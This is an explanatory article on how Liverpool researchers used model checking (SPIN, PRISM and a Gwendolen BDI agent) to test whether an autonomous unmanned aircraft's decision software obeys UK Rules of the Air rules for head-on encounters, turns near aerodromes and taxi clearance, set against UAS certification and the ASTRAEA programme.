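# Model checking an autonomous aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air

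## Why an aircraft without a pilot poses a new certification problem

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its ground station, data links and other supporting equipment. A large UAS needs certification before it can fly routinely in civil airspace. The regulator, which in the UK is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), reviews the manufacturer's evidence that the design meets the safety requirements for its use, and issues a type certificate if the evidence is good enough. Regulators and manufacturers developed this procedure during a century when aircraft had pilots on board.

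Between 2011 and 2014, four researchers in Liverpool and at Daresbury, in Cheshire, tried one way of extending certification to aircraft without a pilot. They rewrote some of the UK's Rules of the Air, the legal rules on how aircraft must fly and move on the ground, as logical formulas. They then used model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a program, to find out whether the decision-making software of a simulated aircraft ever broke those rules.

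### The part the manufacturer never had to certify

The manufacturer of an airliner has to show that its structure, engines and autopilot are safe, but it may assume that a suitably qualified crew will fly the aircraft, because pilots are licensed separately. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) starts from this division of responsibility. When software decides when to turn, or whether to wait for permission to taxi, those decisions become part of the product, and no licensing examiner has ever tested them. The manufacturer then has to show that they endanger nobody, and in 2011 no regulator had settled what evidence would be enough.

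In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, an overview of civil aircraft above 150 kg, Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) distinguish between "safe to fly", which concerns the vehicle's design, and "flown safely", which concerns how somebody operates it. With a pilot on board, different authorities can handle the two under different rules. Without one, much of "flown safely" also becomes a matter of design, and the operating rules fit badly because their drafters assumed there would be a pilot. The duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft is the obvious example.

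An unmanned aircraft usually has a pilot on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation, holds that a remote pilot is essential wherever an unmanned aircraft flies near other civil aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, accept this and assume that the remote pilot can override the software at any moment, but they point out that radio links fail. An aircraft that loses its link is autonomous until the link returns, perhaps for only a few seconds, and the system making decisions on board during that time needs certification like any other avionics. Delayed signals cause some of the same problems as a lost link. Dopping-Hepenstal, in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, notes that signals routed through satellites arrive late, and that a lapse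 of a few seconds would be unacceptable on the approaches to Heathrow.

So the problem exists even if nobody wants a fully autonomous aircraft, and that seems to me the strongest reason to take it seriously.

In the meantime the UK kept most of these aircraft away from everybody else. They could fly in segregated airspace, which the authorities close to all other users for the duration, or else within the operator's sight and below 400 feet. Non-segregated airspace is the ordinary kind that airliners, gliders and police helicopters share. A pipeline survey or a search at sea is hardly worth flying if someone has to clear the sky first, so manufacturers wanted access to shared airspace. According to Cameron, Webster and colleagues (2011), in *Certification of a Civil UAS*, the CAA's guidance set three conditions for it:

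- safety: the UAS must be no less safe than a crewed aircraft;
- equivalence: it must be able to comply with the existing aviation rules;
- transparency: it must not need special services from air traffic control or impose on other airspace users.

These were guidelines, and detailed requirements did not follow quickly. Manufacturers were waiting for regulations before they spent money on an aircraft, but regulators wanted to examine an aircraft before writing any.

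### Obedience to the rules as evidence of good piloting

The Liverpool proposal starts from the fact that regulators already know how to certify an airframe and an automatic flight control system. Webster and colleagues therefore identify the main difference between a UAS and a piloted aircraft, "possibly the only" one, as the program that makes the high-level decisions, plus whatever directly supports it, such as its power supply. Certification must then also show that this program decides as a pilot should. Human behaviour in general is very hard to analyse, but pilots are supposed to follow a written standard, the Rules of the Air. If every choice the program can make conforms to these rules, the regulator has at least some evidence that the software is a fit replacement for a pilot.

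In their technical report *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues wanted the program to make the decisions a human pilot *would* make. In the later conference paper, they changed this to the decisions a pilot *should* make. This is much easier to test, because one can start from the regulations instead of needing records of how real pilots behave, including tired and careless ones.

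A pilot perceives as well as decides, so it is a little hasty to conclude from the pilot's absence that the decision program is the difference. Cameron and colleagues describe the human senses as a complex and adaptable sensor suite that the aircraft loses along with the pilot, and Dopping-Hepenstal lists things an onboard pilot notices without trying, such as odd vibrations, a bird strike and the smell of burning. Proving that a program always turns away from traffic it has registered does not establish that it will register the traffic.

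Besides following the Rules, pilots need airmanship, the judgement expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. This includes knowing when to depart from a rule for safety. Webster and colleagues write that conformity to the Rules is not sufficient for certification and would supply "one piece of evidence" in an application.

The researchers used the Rules of the Air Regulations 2007, which the CAA published in CAP 393, its collection of air navigation law. The Rules ran to around 15,000 words plus pictures, and ranged from which way to turn when two aircraft meet head-on (to the right) to who may give permission to taxi. The drafters wrote for people who already knew how to fly, and the researchers found the text "neither precise nor unambiguous". Some rules depend on what is likely, or on what another pilot intends. For a first attempt, the researchers picked a handful of rules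 that looked clear.

The method has three parts: a model or design of the aircraft's decision-making, a set of formulas representing the chosen rules, and a tool that checks the model against the formulas. A formula may not mean what the rule means, and the model may not match the software that would fly the aircraft. Webster and colleagues acknowledge both problems but set the second aside by assuming that standard verification techniques had already shown that the control system corresponds to the model.

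### Model checking and three logical symbols

Developers usually gain confidence in software by running it many times and seeing what happens. Cameron and colleagues also planned to do this, using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a scenario with randomly varied conditions. They expected that potentially billions of scenarios would need investigation, and that even this large a sample could miss a critical failure.

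Model checking examines every possible run of a program, within the limits of the model. The tool starts from the program's initial state, which is everything the program stores at that moment, and steps forward. Wherever two or more things could happen next (a sensor may report an aircraft or may not), it follows one branch to its end, then returns and follows the others. Along the way it tests a property, a requirement written as a logical formula. If a run violates the property, the tool stops and reports the failure, usually with enough detail for an engineer to trace the steps that led there. If it finds no violation on any branch, the property holds for every run of that model.

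The drawback is the number of branches. Twenty independent yes-or-no sensor readings already allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and each further reading doubles the number. Computer scientists call this the state space explosion, and it is the main reason people who use model checkers keep their models small by leaving out whatever they think they can.

The properties must be written in a language that can express time, because a statement such as "the aircraft has clearance" can be false at one moment and true at the next. Ordinary logic treats each statement as permanently true or false, so temporal logic adds operators that describe when a statement is true. The Liverpool formulas mainly use three symbols, which can be explained using a passenger lift as an example.

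- ⇒ means "implies". The formula *moving ⇒ doors shut* reads "if the lift is moving, then its doors are shut". It is false only when the lift moves with its doors open. When the lift stands still the formula is true whatever the doors do, which surprises most people at first.
- □ means "always", from now on. *□ doors locked* holds for a lift that the caretaker has taken out of service for good: at no later moment do its doors unlock.
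- ◇ means "eventually", now or at some later moment. *◇ lift arrives* promises that the lift will come. It sets no deadline, so a lift that turns up next Thursday satisfies it.

Useful requirements combine these symbols. For a lift, *□(moving ⇒ doors shut)* means that whenever the lift is moving, its doors are shut. *□(button pressed ⇒ ◇ lift arrives)* means that whenever the button is pressed, the lift eventually arrives. Webster and colleagues warn against confusing □(x ⇒ y) with x ⇒ □y. If the safety rule were written as *moving ⇒ □ doors shut*, it would mean that if the lift is moving now, its doors will never open again.

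A formula for an aircraft has the same form. For example, "Whenever another aircraft approaches head-on, the aircraft's direction is to the right" becomes □(object approaching ⇒ direction right). In the later studies, the program under test was a rational agent, which chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The formulas refer to those beliefs.

### The Virtual Engineering Centre and ASTRAEA

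Michael Fisher was professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool, and Mike Jump lectured there in engineering. Matt Webster and Neil Cameron were postdoctoral researchers at the university's Virtual Engineering Centre at Daresbury Laboratory. The university had set up the centre with the North West Aerospace Alliance, BAE Systems, Airbus, the engineering firm Morson Projects and the laboratory's parent body, to help aerospace companies in the region design and test products as computer simulations. One of its case studies was the certification of a civil UAS, which used a simulated flight from Aberporth in west Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland. Webster and colleagues thank Charles Patchett and Ben Gorry of BAE Systems for advice. Patchett led the company's Autonomous Systems Research Group, and Gorry headed a software and safety group. The first model of the aircraft's controller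 came out of consultations with Patchett's group. By 2015 Patchett was at Liverpool and writing with Jump and Fisher.

The larger British effort was ASTRAEA (Autonomous Systems Technology Related Airborne Evaluation and Assessment), which FlightGlobal traces to the Department of Trade and Industry in July 2004. It aimed to get unmanned aircraft into shared airspace. The first phase began in 2006 with £32 million, half of it public money. The industrial partners, under their later names, were Airbus, AOS, BAE Systems, Cobham, QinetiQ, Rolls-Royce and Thales. The twelve topics included "good airmanship" and "decision modelling", which Dopping-Hepenstal, the programme's director, describes as work towards a certifiable onboard system that would replicate all of a pilot's reasoning. The phase ended in 2008 with simulated missions.

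FlightGlobal (2009) reported that government money for a second phase was late and that the companies planned to start on their own funds on 1 May 2009. Aero-Mag's *TSB to invest £4.5m into autonomous UAS technology* puts the public support that followed at £4.5 million from the Technology Strategy Board, a government innovation agency, and up to £10 million more from regional and devolved bodies. One of the two projects funded was called Autonomy and Decision Making. Equipment from this phase was flown on a Jetstream airliner that BAE Systems had converted so that the pilots could take their hands off the controls. In April 2013 the Jetstream flew from Warton in Lancashire to Inverness under the command of a pilot on the ground. It was a surrogate for an unmanned aircraft, and a human safety pilot oversaw the flight, as the Aerospace Technology Institute's *ASTREA3a* records.

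Phase 3 began in January 2014, lasted 18 months and cost £1.26 million. It continued the partners' earlier work on "virtual certification", a paper exercise meant to break the deadlock between manufacturers and regulators. They took the certification documents for the Jetstream 31, amended them as if the aircraft had been converted to fly without a crew, and sent them to the CAA for comment. Patchett and colleagues thought it unlikely that any UAS would ever be certified on virtual evidence, but they expected such work to help a test team decide where to look for problems. The government ended its funding in September 2015 in favour of smaller projects. A year later, according to FlightGlobal, BAE Systems put £400,000 of its own money into 17 more Jetstream flights.

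The record does not show that the Liverpool studies were part of ASTRAEA. Webster and colleagues name ASTRAEA and its second phase as "tasked with meeting this regulatory challenge", and Cameron and colleagues describe it as a separate project. In their acknowledgements, from the 2011 technical report to the 2014 journal article, the Liverpool researchers credit the Virtual Engineering Centre and its backers, the Northwest Regional Development Agency and the European Regional Development Fund. The University of Liverpool laboratory's web page, *Autonomous Vehicles*, also names the centre as its collaborator on unmanned aircraft. Lancaster University lists eight universities in ASTRAEA's first phase, and Liverpool is not among them, although it could have joined later. ASTRAEA's trials used decision-making software from AOS, according to sUAS News' *UK moving fast toward virtual pilots*.

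BAE Systems and Airbus still belonged to both ventures, and both received public money from the North West, as Science|Business' *UK government to invest £16 million in new technologies for unmanned flights* shows for ASTRAEA. The 2012 and 2014 papers cite a conference talk on ASTRAEA's virtual certification. The Liverpool team also appears to have borrowed a scenario from ASTRAEA. FlightGlobal reported that one of ASTRAEA's simulated flights went from Aberporth to Sumburgh (Dopping-Hepenstal remembers the destination as Inverness), and the Liverpool team later gave its own aircraft the same route. None of these links involved a grant, a dataset or software from ASTRAEA.

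### The papers in order

- 2011, technical report: Webster and colleagues check three rules with three different tools, one of which handles probabilities.
- August 2011, a modelling and simulation conference in Portland, Oregon: Cameron and colleagues describe the flight simulator and the place of model checking beside it.
- September 2011, the computer safety conference SAFECOMP in Naples: Webster and colleagues publish the three-rule study, now without the probabilistic part.
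- June 2012, an aerospace computing conference in Garden Grove, California: Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, add physical distance, so that they can check a 500-foot separation rule.
- 2014, *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*: Webster and colleagues bring the work together and extend it to 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews about airmanship.

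## The first check: three rules and a simple controller

For their first attempt in 2011, Webster and colleagues chose three rules. They took the wording of two from *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*.

- The head-on rule (rule 10): if two aircraft meet nose to nose, or nearly so, and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right".
- The left-turn rule (rule 12): an aircraft flying near an aerodrome must "make all turns to the left unless ground signals otherwise indicate", or unless air traffic control there authorises something else.
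- The taxi rule (rule 40): without permission, an aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome's apron, where aircraft park, or on its manoeuvring area, which includes the runways.

The head-on rule has hardly changed since. The current version, in the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, has "heading" where the 2007 text had "course".

The researchers wanted clearly worded rules that would apply to an ordinary flight by a powered aircraft, from taxiing to landing. They left out rules with specific heights or distances because their model would not include positions. The head-on rule was their example of detect and avoid, noticing other aircraft and manoeuvring to prevent a collision (the 2011 papers call it "sense and avoid"). The taxi rule was their example of partial autonomy, where the aircraft acts by itself but asks a human before certain steps. They also looked for rules that might conflict,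 since these are harder to program and verify.

The head-on rule and the left-turn rule can conflict. If an aircraft near an aerodrome has to change heading just as another approaches head-on, rule 10 requires a right turn and rule 12 a left turn. Rule 9, on converging aircraft, is expressly subject to rule 10, but rule 12 has no such clause. Rule 8 helps a little by requiring the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. A human pilot would turn right without consulting the rules, but a programmer has to specify which rule takes priority.

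### Four processes and arbitrary alerts

The controller in this first study is a reactive agent, which responds to situations without reasoning about them. It consists of rules such as "IF aircraft approaching head-on THEN turn right". The researchers wrote it in PROMELA, the input language of a model checker called SPIN. A PROMELA program is a set of processes that run side by side and send each other messages. This one has four:

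- The Executive makes the high-level decisions. Its variable *state* holds the current stage of the mission, such as WaitingAtRamp, TakingOff or EmergencyAvoid, and a variable *direction* holds the way the aircraft is turning.
- The sensor unit sends an alert when another aircraft approaches head-on, and a second message when the threat has passed.
- The navigation manager sends messages to change heading, keep the present heading or land.
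- Air traffic control grants or refuses clearance to taxi.

The model does not include the sky, the airframe or the flight controls, so the sensor unit sends alerts at arbitrary moments, and the navigation manager sends its messages the same way. This is easy to write in PROMELA, which lets a programmer list several possible next steps without choosing between them. SPIN then tries all of these steps, and every order in which the four processes could take their turns.

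In 2024, Humphrey and Muñoz of NASA's Langley Research Center used SPIN on drone software. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* defines the kind of model that SPIN searches. The model has a set of states S, a subset S₀ of initial states, a relation → that links each state to its possible successors, and a labelling function L. For each state s, L(s) is the set of simple statements that are true there, such as "direction = Right". A path is a sequence s₀s₁s₂… that starts in S₀ and follows → at every step. The model satisfies a formula if the formula is true of every path.

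On one possible path through the 2011 model, the Executive waits at the ramp, requests clearance, receives it, taxis and takes off. While the aircraft is still near the aerodrome, the navigation manager requests a change of heading and the Executive starts a left turn. An alert then arrives, and the Executive switches to EmergencyAvoid and sets *direction* to Right. When it receives a message that the other aircraft has passed, it resumes the left turn. On neighbouring paths, the alert comes one step earlier or later, or never, or air traffic control refuses the clearance.

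Webster and colleagues write that they made these simplifications "without loss of accuracy". That is fair for their question, which was whether the Executive obeys the rules "according to the information it possesses". Arbitrary alerts cover every order in which a real sensor could send the same messages, as well as orders that no real traffic would produce, but not messages that the model lacks, such as a report of an aircraft converging from the side.

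### The three formulas

The formulas need two symbols besides □ and ⇒: ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The head-on rule, under which the aircraft's direction must be to the right whenever an object approaches, becomes

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

The taxi rule is just as short:

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance)

Whenever the aircraft is taxiing to the holding position by the runway, it has clearance from air traffic control. The left-turn rule takes more work:

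□((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right))

The aircraft does not turn right when it has to change heading near an aerodrome, no object is approaching and nobody has told it otherwise. The single yes-or-no value *toldOtherwise* stands for everything that could justify a right turn, such as ground signals, the pattern of other traffic or an instruction from a controller.

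The clause ¬objectIsApproaching resolves the conflict between the rules. Without it, no controller could satisfy both formulas when the aircraft has to change heading near an aerodrome while another comes straight at it. The head-on formula would require *direction* to be Right, and the left-turn formula would require it not to be. Any model that can reach this situation would therefore fail one of the two checks. With the clause, the left-hand side of the left-turn formula is false whenever an object is approaching, so the aircraft may turn right.

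The researchers added this clause, which is not in rule 12. Few pilots would object to it, but adding it meant choosing which rule takes priority, and SPIN cannot check whether that choice is right.

SPIN found that all three formulas held on every path. Each check took milliseconds and used megabytes of memory. The result is not very surprising. Webster and colleagues call their models "very simple and naive" in the technical report, and the programmers knew which three rules the controller had to obey. The study was meant to find out whether the method was feasible.

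The form of the formulas limits what the pass means. An implication inside □ compares its two sides at the same moment, so it allows no time to react, although a real aircraft needs time to turn. If the model recorded the approaching object one step before the Executive changed direction, SPIN would report a violation. It reported none, so the model presumably changes both values in one step or changes direction before it records the object. This is an inference, because the papers do not print the PROMELA code.

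Also, the three formulas only rule out certain behaviour, so a controller that stayed at the ramp forever and never requested clearance would satisfy them all.

Researchers still write permission rules in the same form as the taxi formula. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes a rule that an aircraft on a runway must always have authorisation to line up there. Its landing rule takes a different form, requiring only that the aircraft not land before it has received clearance. The taxi formula is stricter than this because the clearance must remain on record for as long as the aircraft is taxiing.

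### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

So far, the model has assumed that the sensor unit always reports an approaching aircraft. Real sensors sometimes fail, and regulators require failures to be rarer the more serious their consequences. Answers of "holds" or "does not hold" are little use for checking how often failures occur, so the technical report includes a second version of the model for the PRISM model checker.

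PRISM works with models whose steps have probabilities. According to *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), it computes the probability of the paths from the initial state that satisfy a temporal formula. Translating the controller was fairly simple, but PRISM lacks message channels and loops like PROMELA's, which made the new model harder to build and debug. The team first repeated the earlier checks with a perfect sensor, and all three formulas held with probability 1.

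The team then gave the sensor an accuracy of 95%, meaning that it correctly identifies 95% of the head-on aircraft that require evasive action. In the code, the imperfection is in how the Executive responds to an alert. When an alert arrives in normal flight, then with probability 0.95 the Executive stores its current state, switches to EmergencyAvoid and turns right. With probability 0.05 it carries on as if nothing had happened. The query was

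P=? [G(objectIsApproaching ⇒ state = EmergencyAvoid)]

where G is PRISM's notation for □. It asks for the probability that, throughout a run, the aircraft is in its avoiding state whenever an object is approaching. PRISM returned 0.867.

The reported value is below the sensor's 95% reliability, and Webster and colleagues do not explain the difference. The likely reason is that a run can contain several encounters, and a single miss violates the formula for the whole run. If the misses are independent, the probability of no miss is 0.95² = 0.9025 over two encounters and 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 over three. The reported value lies between the two. A mixture in which about a fifth of runs had two encounters and the rest had three would give 0.867, as would many other mixtures. This explanation is an inference, because the report does not give the number of encounters per run. It is consistent with the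 query, and it implies that the figure would keep falling in a model with longer flights or heavier traffic.

The figure of 0.867 is the probability that a whole run passes without a missed encounter, so it depends on how much traffic the model contains as well as on the sensor. The query covers all paths, and a path on which no other aircraft appears counts as a success because the formula is true there by default. Webster and colleagues instead describe the figure as the share of paths with an approaching object on which the aircraft turns right.

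The model needs separate probabilities for that traffic. If a model leaves a choice completely open, as the PROMELA version did with its alerts, a formula has a minimum and a maximum probability rather than a single value. The single result of 0.867 therefore suggests that the PRISM model assigned a probability to every choice, including whether an alert comes at a given step. The report does not state these probabilities or indicate that the team measured them in real airspace.

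The researchers compare the result with a certification benchmark. They say a single-point failure that could be catastrophic must not occur more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. PRISM's result is a probability per run, while the benchmark is a rate per hour. If one run stood for one hour of flight, which is purely an assumption, the model would miss an aircraft with probability 0.133 in that hour, more than a hundred million times the permitted rate. With three encounters an hour, a sensor could miss no more than about one aircraft in three billion to meet the benchmark.

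Not every miss would lead to a collision, because the head-on rule says the other aircraft should also turn right. The comparison mainly shows how far a single sensor with 95% accuracy is from what regulators require of a component whose failure alone could be catastrophic. The experiment's method is more useful than this result, because an engineer can change 0.95 to 0.99 and run the query again to see how much the better sensor helps.

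The model includes missed aircraft but not false alarms. Webster and colleagues rightly consider false alarms less of a problem for the head-on rule. Near an aerodrome, though, a false alarm would send the aircraft to the right when the left-turn rule applies. If *objectIsApproaching* records the alert and not a real aircraft, the left-turn formula would be true despite the right turn.

Later researchers still check the logic and calculate the effects of chance events separately. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses exhaustive tools for a robot's logic and timing, and a PRISM model for random disturbances such as collisions and radiation spikes. Researchers now also model the sensor in much more detail. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, with separate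 error rates for each position. Its neural network is right 84.2% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre, but only 36.8% of the time when the aircraft has drifted to the left. In that case the network usually reports that the aircraft is in the centre, a dangerous error that an average over all positions would hide. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces the single detection rate with a range so that, with a stated level of confidence, the calculation does not overstate safety.

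Requirements can now include probabilities too. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes the requirement that, during automatic take-off, the perception system must detect any runway intrusion at the next time point with probability above 0.99. This probability applies to each detection, which avoids the ambiguity of a figure for a whole run.

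### SPIN on NASA's ICAROUS, and newer work

The Liverpool team invented its controller for the study, whereas Humphrey and Muñoz used SPIN on existing software, NASA's ICAROUS prototype for autonomous drones. ICAROUS includes modules for detect and avoid and for staying inside permitted areas. Humphrey and Muñoz translated part of its C++ and Python code into PROMELA by hand, keeping the names and structure close to the original so that they could compare the two. Their model covers the decision module, the guidance module and the simulator that runs them, but not the module that monitors other traffic.

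The researchers started from a known fault. After take-off, the routine that starts the flight plan did not run when it should, and the developers had added code to start it by hand. In the first version of the model, the aircraft took off and the program then looped forever, because nothing set the mission stage to "flight". Checking a formula of the form ◇(stage = flight) exposed this. After the researchers fixed it, the routine ran repeatedly and kept resetting the flight plan. They fixed that too, then found that the routine never shut down properly when landing took priority. The fourth version of the model satisfied the formulas.

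The 2011 formulas could not have revealed the first of these faults, because an aircraft stuck after take-off breaks none of the three rules. Checking ICAROUS for this fault required formulas with ◇ ("eventually").

Humphrey and Muñoz then put their changes into an experimental copy of the real software, which passed 43 of its 44 integration tests. The one failure involved the traffic module they had left out of the model. The state space explosion also limited what they could check. SPIN could check that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in order, but it could not finish when they extended the formula to all the waypoints of a six-point flight plan, even with much more memory.

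ICAROUS had been model checked before. *Verification driven development of ICAROUS* (2017) reports deadlocks and other unwanted behaviour that led to changes in the design and source code. NASA's use of SPIN goes back further. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report that it found five errors in how concurrent processes interacted in a deep-space craft's autonomy software. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. That project, too, needed a lot of translation by hand. Model checking is still the usual way to verify autonomous machines. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed.

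Hand translation is a weak point because a proof about the model can't rule out mistakes that exist only in the code. Some recent projects check the code directly. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes running a bounded model checker, which searches only up to a set number of steps, on the C code of a collision avoidance system. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. The researchers treated the sensor readings as arbitrary numbers, much as the Liverpool team had let alerts arrive at arbitrary moments. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers the calculation that comes before an alert, in which software uses positions and velocities to work out whether two aircraft are getting too close. The 2011 model had no such calculation.

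Other researchers look for faults in drone software without attempting a proof. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. It found seven types of failure in how a small drone's software switches between modes. The development team had found only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) used an AI agent to audit PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. The agent reported 428 possible flaws, and manual checks confirmed 107, including two duplicates. Some of the rejected reports required the autopilot to be in two incompatible modes at once. SPIN avoids this error within its model because it reports only states it has reached step by step from the start. However, SPIN searched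 only four small processes in 2011, while the audit covered complete autopilots in real use.

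## The agent that takes the pilot's decisions

The controller that SPIN checked was a list of fixed responses. In the second half of the same 2011 paper, Webster and colleagues rewrote the Executive as a rational agent and checked it against the same three rules.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do, which he set out in *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Programmers adopted the theory, and *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces the resulting programming languages to Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System of 1987.

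A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores beliefs, which are its information about itself and its surroundings and may be incomplete or wrong. It also stores desires, the things it is meant to bring about, and intentions, the steps it has committed itself to. The agent chooses only from a library of plans that the programmer wrote in advance, picking whichever plan fits its current beliefs and goals. In their 2014 article, Webster and colleagues stress that the vocabulary is a metaphor. A "belief" is an entry in a database, not a mental state.

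The vocabulary does separate facts that are easy to run together. Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, gives definitions for Gwendolen, the agent language that the team used, in which desires are called goals. Applied to taxiing, they come out as follows:

- "The aircraft is taxiing" is a fact about the world, whatever the program has stored.
- "The agent believes it is taxiing" means that *taxiing* is in its belief database, or follows from the database by the agent's reasoning rules.
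- "The agent wants to taxi" means that taxiing is among its goals.
- "The agent intends to taxi" means that taxiing is among its goals and it has selected a plan for it.

An aircraft with jammed brakes may believe it is taxiing while it stands still.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that engineers care what ordinary software does and when, but with autonomous software it is often vital to know why as well. A neural network can also act without a human, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) add in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that after an accident or a near miss, an operator may have to report what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve, and that a BDI agent holds both in readable form. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy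 in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for a system's executive decisions, partly because engineers can check the same program code that will later run.

The argument is strong against a neural network but weaker against the team's own PROMELA controller, because a rule such as "IF aircraft approaching head-on THEN turn right" is also readable. Gwendolen's advantage over PROMELA was mostly convenience. Beliefs and goals are built into Gwendolen, whereas a PROMELA programmer would have to construct them from variables and processes. The matching model checker, Agent JPF (AJPF), has operators for beliefs and goals, so an engineer can look up what the agent believed and intended when a property failed. However, checking one rule took minutes or hours instead of milliseconds.

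The record of a decision shows which plan ran and which beliefs allowed it, but not whether the programmer was right to write that plan.

### The agent and the autopilot

Fisher and colleagues describe a layered architecture that many autonomous systems share. The agent makes discrete choices, such as which destination to head for or whether to abandon a route, but does not move the aircraft's control surfaces itself. Below it, a conventional control system continuously holds the course, and below that is the hardware. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the control system can fly there, and the agent acts again only if something unexpected happens or a new choice comes up.

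Information from the sensors has to be simplified on its way to the agent. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8° at 161.3 knots. The agent could store those numbers, round them to 540, 220 and 160, or keep only the belief that separation from the aircraft is safe. In the other direction, an action such as *turnToHeading(0)* becomes a command to the heading control system, which alters course until the heading is 0°.

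This division makes an exhaustive check practical. A position or speed can take infinitely many values, but an agent that only receives alerts such as "too close" has to handle a finite set of situations. The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model that combines discrete states with equations for continuous motion. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that such models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, and they argue that mixing discrete and continuous code makes both harder to understand and reuse.

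Verifying the agent alone gives a weaker guarantee than a traditional safety property. The traditional property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. For the agent alone, it becomes □B(agent, ¬bad), where B is the belief operator, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Fisher and colleagues defend this by comparing the agent to a person, whose behaviour they say we regard as safe if the person takes account of all the available information and competently makes the safest choice. That seems fair as a standard for blame, but a passenger in the other aircraft also needs the agent's beliefs to be true. Fisher and colleagues accept that somebody must separately analyse how accurate and reliable the beliefs are.

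### How a Gwendolen plan works

Researchers at Liverpool and Durham designed Gwendolen specifically for agents intended for verification. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of deeds. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or goal, and the guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. If the event occurs and the guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds.

Webster and colleagues introduce the language in their technical report with an agent that has only one plan:

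`+!p requestTaxiClearance : B my_name(Name) ∧ ¬↑atc tell(Name, requestTaxi) <- ↑atc tell(Name, requestTaxi)`

Everything before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means "add", and !p marks a goal to perform some act, so the plan becomes relevant when the agent acquires the goal of requesting taxi clearance. The guard, between the colon and the arrow, requires that the agent believes it has a name and that it has not already sent this request to air traffic control. The deed, after the arrow, is to send the request.

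The agent starts with the belief *my_name(uav)* and the goal *requestTaxiClearance*. The goal triggers the plan. Gwendolen matches the variable *Name* with *uav*, finds no earlier message, and sends the request. If the same goal came up again, the guard would be false, so the agent would not repeat the request.

A larger agent usually has several intentions in progress, each with its own queue of deeds. According to Dennis, in each cycle the 2024 version of Gwendolen selects an intention, finds the plans that apply, takes the first, carries out one deed, and then collects new perceptions and messages. It moves to another intention in the next cycle.

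When an agent takes turns between intentions, one can disrupt another. In one of the manual's exercises, a rescue robot finds rubble and switches on its warning lights, but an alarm sends it back to its starting square before it tries to lift the rubble. It then tries to lift the rubble from there. To prevent this, Gwendolen has a *lock* deed, which keeps the agent on one intention until it reaches *unlock*.

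### The Executive in 2011 and 2014

The Executive in the 2011 conference paper has 44 plans, up from 36 in the technical report. Its initial beliefs are that it is waiting at the ramp and has no direction, and its initial goal is to run its startup procedure. It then taxies, holds, lines up, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. Only the Executive is a Gwendolen agent. The team wrote the sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control in Java, as part of the agent's environment, because they planned to replace them with a networked flight simulation.

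By 2014 the simulated aircraft had a registration, VEC123, and its Executive communicated with a separate flight control system over a network connection. Webster and colleagues divide its missions into eleven flight phases:

1. waiting at the ramp
2. taxiing
3. holding before the runway
4. lining up
5. lined up and ready
6. take-off
7. cruise
8. emergency avoid
9. approach to the aerodrome
10. landing and stopping
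11. taxiing to the ramp at the destination

Seven subsystems supply the Executive with information: air traffic control communications, the detect-and-avoid sensor, fuel, navigation, the route planner, the vehicle's health and flight phase, and an environment unit that reports weather and closed airspace. The Executive polls them, checking each in turn for new information. The researchers chose polling because it prevents a burst of messages from overwhelming the agent and reduces the number of states that a model checker has to search.

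In the published startup plans, for example, the Executive connects to the environment and queries the vehicle subsystem for the aircraft's current phase. If the reply is that the aircraft is at the ramp, the Executive requests the fuel level, then the position, then taxi clearance, and finally a taxi route from the planner. While it waits for each reply, other plans keep polling.

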